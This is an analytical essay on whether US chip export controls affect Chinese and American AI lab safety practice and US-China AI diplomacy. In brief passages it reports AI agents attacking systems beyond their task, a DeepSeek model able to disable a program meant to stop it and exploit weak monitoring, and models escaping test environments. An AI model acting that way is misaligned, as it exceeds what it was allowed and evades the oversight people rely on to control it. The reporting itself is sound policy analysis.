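If a shortage of chips makes labs careless, Chinese safety practice should have worsened when the United States tightened its export controls and recovered when it loosened them. If a lead makes labs careful, American practice should have improved as the gap grew. It is fairly easy to show that most Chinese labs take fewer visible precautions than the best American ones, but much harder to show that the controls contributed to the difference.

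### How Chinese and American labs compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, regularly asks outside experts to grade the leading AI companies on safety. According to Fortune (2025), the graders for the December 2025 edition used public material and a survey that five of the eight companies answered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) included these grades:

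| Companies | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+, C+, C+ | B-, C+, C- | A-, B, C | D, D, D |
| xAI, Meta | D+, D+ | D, D | C, D- | F, F |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | D-, F, F | D, D, D+ | C-, C-, D+ | F, F, F |

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than people.

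The three leading American labs were well ahead of everyone else. The other two American companies, xAI and Meta, scored higher than the Chinese companies on frameworks but about the same in the other categories, and Meta had the lowest grade of all for information sharing. By July 2026, Alibaba had moved from last place in December to above xAI in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave failing grades to one American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral).

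Chinese companies publish safety test results less often than these grades might suggest. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. The count has no American equivalent, and it includes many small variants of the same model, which lowers the percentage. The companies may also have run tests that they did not publish.

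In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards on DeepSeek's and American models using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The Commerce Department also runs the chip controls, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests.

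A Chinese AI safety group has since tested a newer DeepSeek model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but could still turn off a program designed to stop it and take advantage of weak monitoring. On long tasks, it could also fall for deceptive instructions.

China is stricter than the United States in one respect. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. No American federal law requires anything similar. But the Chinese tests are mainly about political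 content, discrimination and privacy, so a model can pass without anyone checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The results go to regulators, which is another reason so few are public.

### Whether Chinese practice followed the chip controls

The first broad American controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Chinese chatbot developers have almost no safety record from before the controls. Later changes are more useful for before-and-after comparisons, because they came at different times and some tightened the rules while others loosened them.

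DeepSeek's grades do not follow those changes. It failed in the July 2025 edition of the index, three months after Washington blocked Nvidia's H20. It rose to a D in December, after Washington had allowed the H20 again, and failed once more in July 2026, six months after Washington eased the rules on the stronger H200. The index also changes its questions and graders between editions, so a one-grade difference may mean little.

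Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a better case because the United States singled it out. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign a set of international safety commitments in Seoul. Washington put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Its grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) then rose from an F that July to a D in December, and the index noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risks. The grades provide no evidence that losing access to American suppliers made Z.ai less careful.

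China also introduced more AI rules, and its companies made more safety promises, while the controls were in force. In December 2024, the same month Washington cut off China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Beijing has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law with provisions on AI risk took effect in January 2026. DeepSeek's later failing grade suggests that a company can make such a promise without changing much.

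All this is evidence against a collapse in Chinese precautions. It does not rule out a smaller effect, like the one that may have appeared among trailing players in the volunteer experiment. If a lab published nothing about its testing, outsiders could not tell whether it had cut that testing from six weeks to three.

### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case for using an American lead to allow more caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments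 then seek coordination with authoritarian states.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law to put this into practice. Its most original part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the chip controls while seeking safety coordination with China.

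Rhodium Group summarised the reasoning of Anthropic and many hawks as a strict condition, that the United States can safely slow down only if China slows too. By the account in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's November claim is milder: the American lead is already large enough to afford reasonable precautions, and Washington has other ways to restrain China than by racing it. The argument seems to run as follows:

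1. Labs need time to make each new model safe before they use it to build a stronger one.
2. They can take that time without falling behind China only as long as the lead lasts.
3. Chip controls and measures against distillation slow China down, so they lengthen the lead.
4. A longer lead allows a longer slowdown, and an agreement with China could extend it further.

On this reading, the United States could take the first precautions whatever China does, but how far it can go depends on denying China the means to catch up. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that American action on chips and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, at least double the current one, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. China's commerce ministry, however, attacked the September essay, which had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, as Stan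 (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects to the second step. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. In Lifland's view, the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and return to slow development only if negotiations fail. If Lifland is right, even a 24-month lead would mainly give the United States time to negotiate.

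Others doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei assumes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls that claim "more asserted than demonstrated" and wonders how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing as a policy with two priorities: avoiding anything that slows a country's own development, and trying to slow its competitors'. Amodei would give up the first priority but keep the second, which is much easier for Beijing to see.

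Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why supporters of racing think restraint is pointless. In their example, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so racing is the better choice whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out much of the danger to the winner. Suppose the added risk lowers a racing country's payoff by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint, but racing when the other side races is worth 0.5, which is still better than nothing. Each country would now hold back if it expected the other to. Denial could then do harm by convincing China that the United States intends to race.

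### What American labs and Washington did with the lead

The US government took its most drastic precaution in June 2026, when it forced two of the country's most capable models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). It used an export control, this time on an American company's software. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, the administration acted because Amazon had told it about a jailbreak of Fable and it thought Amodei was not taking the problem seriously enough. It lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). Washington was evidently willing to give up some weeks of customer use even though Chinese labs were less than a year behind. But it was reacting to one security flaw, and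 a shutdown of this kind interrupts sales more than research.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, as it disclosed that November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

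- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that it mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Outside audits and board oversight would still be an improvement at companies such as xAI if done seriously. The accord does not limit speed, and Gan finds that it does not slow the race in a model of competing labs, because each lab gains as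 much as before from going faster.

Other promises became weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers concluded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development under certain conditions. These companies are among those with the most chips in the world, and a pause would slow them far more than an audit would.

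Incidents, rather than a wider lead over China, seem to have made American labs more careful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought China closer to the leading American models in July 2026, two months before Amodei called for a slowdown. In his essay, he cited faster progress and a frightening incident. The accord also followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The American lead may still have made caution easier to defend in Washington.

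### What safety rules cost beside the lead

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race to China. Leavy (2026) made this argument in a September headline, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Whether they are right depends on which rules they mean.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of complying with the main American AI bills of 2025, which required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic misuse. He put testing at about $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train, or 0.1 percent of the total. People at AI labs suggested 1 percent, to allow for complexity, staff and delay. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1 percent. If the United States could train a model 10 times larger than China's best,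 it could still train one about 9.8 times larger with all these measures in place. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the measures would shorten that lead by three to six days.

Large chip sales to China would have reduced the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress forecast that such sales would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from about 31-fold to less than twofold in 2026. Actual sales were small, but some of the people who warned that safety rules would help China had supported selling the chips.

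These are estimates of money, though, and the race is about time. If a law makes a company wait a month for an inspector's approval, the company loses up to a month however little the inspection costs. Lifland's estimates for stricter measures come from a model of how AI speeds up its own development:

| Measure | Estimated delay to American AI | Share of a six-to-nine-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
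| Rules in the 2025 bills (from Alexander's figures) | 3 to 6 days | 1 to 3 percent |
| Six-week delay to one large training run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days | About 1 percent |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | About 4 weeks | 10 to 15 percent |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 40 to 80 percent |

The delays in the last two rows are delays in reaching AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The shares are based on the assumption that Chinese labs keep their pace when American labs slow down. If Chinese labs rely heavily on copying, they would slow down too, and the United States would lose less of its lead.

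The slogan is therefore wrong about testing and disclosure but partly right about long waiting periods, which could use up most of the current lead. If the lead were 24 months, the longer wait would use up only about a fifth of it.

Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental standards. One review that Abiri cites found that these standards generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. That supports Alexander's view that moderate rules impose little burden, but evidence from industries like carmaking, where companies have years to redesign an engine, is a poor guide to AI labs, which may lose customers within weeks.

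Some rules may even protect the US lead. Alexander notes that California's safety law makes companies report how they guard their models against theft, and a stolen model could shorten that lead by far more than six days. Visible American caution might also help people in China who want more caution there.

### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

American labs would still be racing if China had no AI industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic, which Karpf considers the current winner, is preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would therefore suit Anthropic, though this does not make Amodei's warnings wrong.

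In their own explanations, the companies also cite competitors at home. According to a review from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic thought a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one because the lab would fall behind market competitors that carried on. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and says companies need government support to coordinate, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

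In Gan's model, three labs race even though they have no foreign rival. Each lab accepts an extra month of delay only if it would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of the danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083. Without a prize for coming first, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the model shows only that domestic competition could explain the race. It doesn't measure how much of the race is due to China.

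Gan also finds that if all labs published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But Chinese labs would read the discoveries too, so fear of China rules out this way of calming the race at home.

It has a similar effect on regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though the ban never took effect. Abiri notes that its supporters had warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. Most plausibly, domestic rivals largely determine when American labs release their models, while fear of China makes Washington reluctant to impose a limit on all of them. In that case, a wider hardware lead would calm the race only if it changed minds in Washington. Trump responded to the events of 2026, when the lead in chips was already about sevenfold, by saying that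 AI companies should police themselves.

Chinese labs also compete with each other. The nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count released a model about once every two days on average. Some of the pressure on Chinese labs to skip tests probably comes from other Chinese companies.

### Other explanations for the difference

Several things besides the hardware gap could explain why Chinese labs publish less about safety:

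- **Age and size.** The three companies that failed the latest index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all began in 2023. A young company may not yet have a safety team, and a small one may not be able to afford much of one.
- **Law.** China makes companies report to regulators, while California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Some of the difference in publication is simply a difference in what the law demands.
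- **Open-weight release.** Most leading Chinese labs let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can add filters and block abusive customers. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of sufficiently capable models of both kinds, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).
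- **Compute for safety research.** A lab with few chips may spend them all on making its model more capable.

Open-weight release and scarce compute are hard to separate as explanations because the hardware gap may contribute to both. A lab without enough chips to serve millions of customers has a reason to give its model away and let others run it. Comparing only open models, or only labs with equal compute, would then remove part of the effect being measured.

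A lab with plenty of chips does not necessarily spend them on safety. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke the promise. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

The record so far is enough to reject the simplest version of each prediction. Chinese precautions did not visibly collapse when China was denied chips, and a sevenfold advantage in chips did not by itself lead American labs to slow down. The record does not show how much testing Chinese labs would have done with twice as many chips.

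The November 2026 rule on rented chips may allow a better test, because labs that rent heavily abroad should lose more compute than labs that own their chips. If only the renters then start to release models sooner after training or publish fewer test results, that would be much stronger evidence that denying compute to a laggard makes it less careful.

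## Whether dominance has helped the two sides to agree

The United States and China have held official talks on AI since May 2024, and neither has publicly broken them off over chips. The talks have led to a warning channel and several statements about human control, but no limit on what either side may build.

### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start the talks when they met in California in November 2023. Their countries were already in dispute over chips. The United States had issued its second package of controls on 17 October, and the next day Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain.

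American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva for talks on AI on 14 May 2024, a week after Washington revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. American technology officials faced a Chinese team led by a diplomat responsible for North America. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round of talks.

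Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. The United States had just ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and two weeks after the meeting it also cut off China's access to high-bandwidth memory. China retaliated by restricting mineral exports but did not withdraw the statement on nuclear weapons.

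The Lima statement is firmer than most of what followed, because both governments published the same commitment. They gave up little by making it, since no leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war and the promise doesn't slow any lab. The statement leaves open how far AI may help to detect an attack or recommend a response. That could matter more, because a president with ten minutes to decide depends heavily on what the warning system shows.

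### The channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Washington had eased its chip rules in January, but that was not enough to produce an agreement on AI.

Expectations for their September meeting in Washington were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi sounded more interested in cooperation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that he told Trump the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other".

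The United States and China came away from the summit with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. If an American lab's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A prompt message could prevent a mistaken reprisal. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit took place.

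The channel is still mostly an outline. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

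Either side can also leave a working hotline unanswered. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had one since 2008, but China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sending an alert about AI has another disadvantage, because it reveals to a rival what a model can do and that its owner lost control of it. American labs run more agents on more chips, so Washington would probably have more incidents to report.

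The two governments' announcements even used different names for the technology. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called it "super intelligence" (SI) and said that China had agreed to the term. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both have agreed.

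### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

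Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but had not discussed what the minimum would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

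The promise about military decisions comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways: humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI would not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major military operation would begin without human involvement. A drone that chooses its own targets after a general has ordered the attack would break the first rule but satisfy the third. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

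China's official account is more reserved. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua attributed this view to Xi alone, though it reported a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. The article did not mention guardrails, military decisions or chips. Beijing may well accept what Trump and Bessent described, but it did not say so in this account.

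Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that China had ordered few. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

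Outsiders can check only some of these promises:

| Promise | Who has stated it | What outsiders could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Both governments | Whether each repeats it in its military doctrine, but not how its command systems work |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments | Whether delegations meet, and who attends |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Whether each side names contacts, defines an incident and runs a test |
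| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent, as an expectation | Whether the two sides publish or adopt any common method |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Nothing until someone defines them |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Very little without access to weapons and command software |

### Whether pressure helped

The United States tightened its rules on rented chips on 16 November, and the leaders met three days later. Supporters of denial can take this as a sign that pressure gets China to negotiate. A comparison with the May 2026 meeting gives their view some support, since that meeting followed a loosening of the rules and produced nothing on AI, while the November meeting produced at least some promises.

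But the November rule cannot have caused the Shenzhen meeting, because the two sides had agreed in September to meet there, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The dialogue and the channel also date from September. If pressure helped, it must have been the accumulated effect of four years of controls. Such pressure should have produced a Chinese concession, but it's hard to find one in 2026. Xi had already called for keeping AI under human control in his 2023 initiative, before most of the controls were imposed, and he still wanted that in Shenzhen.

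Talks may also survive despite the pressure. China attended the meetings in Geneva and Lima, though each came within about a week of a new American restriction. Beijing does break off talks in protest, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has never publicly done so over chips, which is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that denying China chips destroys diplomacy.

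Still, the summit's survival is little evidence that talks on AI would survive. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and he also had tariffs, Taiwan and the trade truce to discuss. Talks on AI have been tied to trade talks all year. The two sides discussed AI during their economic consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent was central to both the AI and trade talks. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too, whatever the state of the chip rules.

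Beijing also had reason to see the November rule as a product of American domestic politics. Trump arrived during what CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions* called a widening scandal over American chips reaching China, and his cabinet was divided about the response. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials had said beforehand that he would not raise the Nvidia affair with Xi. Seeing the rule as a domestic measure would have allowed Beijing to overlook it, at least during the summit.

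The agreements may contain too little to show whether pressure helps or hurts. I think this is true of limits, because the two sides haven't agreed to any. A channel for warnings would help both countries whether the compute gap was twofold or twentyfold, and promises to keep humans involved in some unspecified way don't require either side to give up an advantage. The record does show that chip controls and talks can coexist.

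The United States, the leading side, has resisted limits more openly than China. Trump rejected strong regulation in Shenzhen, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned after the September summit that dialogue must not turn into global governance. Xi asked for more coordination on each occasion. This resembles the treaty models in which a side that is far ahead has little reason to bargain. But the American resistance could equally reflect Trump's dislike of domestic regulation, and Xi's requests were so vague that they committed him to nothing. Nobody has tested those requests by offering China a specific limit that would also bind American labs.

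### What Beijing says about chips and safety

Chinese officials regularly complain about the controls when they discuss AI governance, usually in general terms that are clearly aimed at the United States. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to develop AI. The resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and named the shortage of chips as an obstacle to progress.

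Beijing has complained about US export controls, but it has not publicly made lifting them a condition for discussing safety. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. Chinese officials seem to have made their specific requests for relief in trade talks. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. They apparently offered nothing on AI safety in return.

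Prominent Chinese scholars have mostly asked both sides to keep AI safety separate from their rivalry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in the South China Morning Post in February 2025 that cooperation on AI safety must rise above geopolitical interference. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Shanghai that July called for verifiable red lines for AI and did not make chip sales a condition. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press after the September summit that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could help the relationship stay stable.

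These are public positions, and scholars in China have limited room to depart from official policy. The positions may also suit Beijing tactically. Asking for chips in return for safety would concede that China depends on American hardware, just when the government is telling its companies to manage without it.

Triolo's 2025 essay in The Cairo Review gives the strongest version of the opposing view. He argued that American policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime and would keep doing so, because no set of guardrails can work worldwide without China. He had watched Chinese experts present their new network of AI safety institutions at a closed meeting in Paris that February, and he thought the chance to work with them was slipping away. The 2026 talks count against the claim that controls rule out official contact. They don't refute his larger point, because without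 the controls the two sides might have had common tests or limits by now, and they have neither.

### What the bloc could do with its control of chips

A bloc that makes nearly all the advanced chips could use that position to verify an agreement. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to do this, in which each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would log its training runs, and inspectors would check that the records on a random sample of chips matched the log. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory so that a developer could not hide any.

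Inspectors can rely on a small sample of chips. Suppose China declares 500,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a banned training run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. They would therefore catch the run about 95 percent of the time after checking fewer than one chip in a thousand.

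But this works only for chips on the list, and denying China chips encourages smuggling and domestic production, which supply chips that are not on it. The arrangement is also one-sided, because control of the supply chain helps the United States count China's chips but does not help China count American ones. China would need inspectors inside American data centres to do that, and American market power does not provide them.

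Chips could also report where they are. A chip answers a coded message from a computer at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that computer, or about 1,000 if the message went through fibre. Nvidia has built such software. The method would give the United States a cheap way to detect smuggling and could also help to verify a treaty.

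Beijing has been hostile to the idea. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20's alleged security risks, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, but China has already lost its supply once and can reasonably wonder whether a feature that locates a chip could also help someone disable it or select a data centre to attack. China might accept a device that both sides had designed and could take apart, but it's unlikely to accept one that the US government, which restricts the chip sales, imposes as a condition of sale.

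The bloc could also offer hardware in exchange for limits. Dario Amodei proposed a broad version of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would use its lead to isolate its adversaries and then offer them AI's benefits if they gave up competing with it. From Beijing's point of view, China would be getting supplies in return for accepting permanent second place. A narrower offer, such as more chips in exchange for verified safety testing, would require much less of China.

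Washington has already traded access to hardware, though not for safety commitments. Its terms for selling the H200 to China included a 25 percent share of the revenue. Beijing also learned from the 2025 magnet deal that it can get relief by withholding minerals, which it probably prefers to accepting inspectors.

If China accepts limits in return for foreign hardware, it has to consider whether the supply would last. Suppose that access to the hardware is worth 10 to China, and that it loses 6 from the limits whether or not Washington keeps its word. The deal is then worth taking only if China puts the chance of continued supply above 60 percent. In 2025 Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and allowed them again within about three months, so China may doubt that the chance is that high.

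The two sides could reduce this risk by trading in small steps, with China's limits lapsing whenever deliveries stop. That would leave the United States exposed, because China could drop a limit overnight and keep every chip it had received. Renting out the chips would fix that, because the owner could end access at once. But Chinese labs would then depend on Washington's permission, which the November rule has just made look temporary.

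China's priorities make the bargain even harder. It has discouraged its companies from buying finished Nvidia chips, so offering more of them may not persuade it to show much restraint. The memory it has asked for would go into Huawei's accelerators. If the United States supplied that memory, and later the machines to make it, it would be giving up the things that keep China dependent and would have less to offer in the next negotiation.

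Nuclear fuel is a possible model for a more trustworthy supply. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons, which was meant to weaken the argument for enriching uranium at home. A similar reserve of compute, in a country that both sides trusted, could continue to serve Chinese users if a new American president changed course. But chips lose their value much faster than uranium, so someone would have to keep buying new ones, and today those would come from the same bloc. A guarantee also won't persuade a country that wants independence for its own sake to give it up. Iran went on enriching uranium after the fuel reserve opened.

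### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed negotiations that neither Washington nor Beijing would lead. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and intends to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

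In November 2023, two weeks after the second package of chip controls, Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Later cooperation was narrower. Ten governments and the European Commission began to build a network of AI safety institutes in 2024 without China as a member. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

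Human control is a sensible place to start, since Trump's officials and Xi both say they want it. Disclosure and independent checks will be harder. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a text, and Washington has already asked the group not to govern AI. Beijing may doubt that Britain, a close American ally, is neutral. Britain also cannot offer China chips or lift other countries' export controls.

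Britain's lack of hardware may be a small advantage, because a British draft would not look like a condition of getting a chip licence. Twenty governments might agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and how soon a country should report one, though they are unlikely to agree on how fast AI should advance. Washington and Beijing also need that definition for the channel between them.
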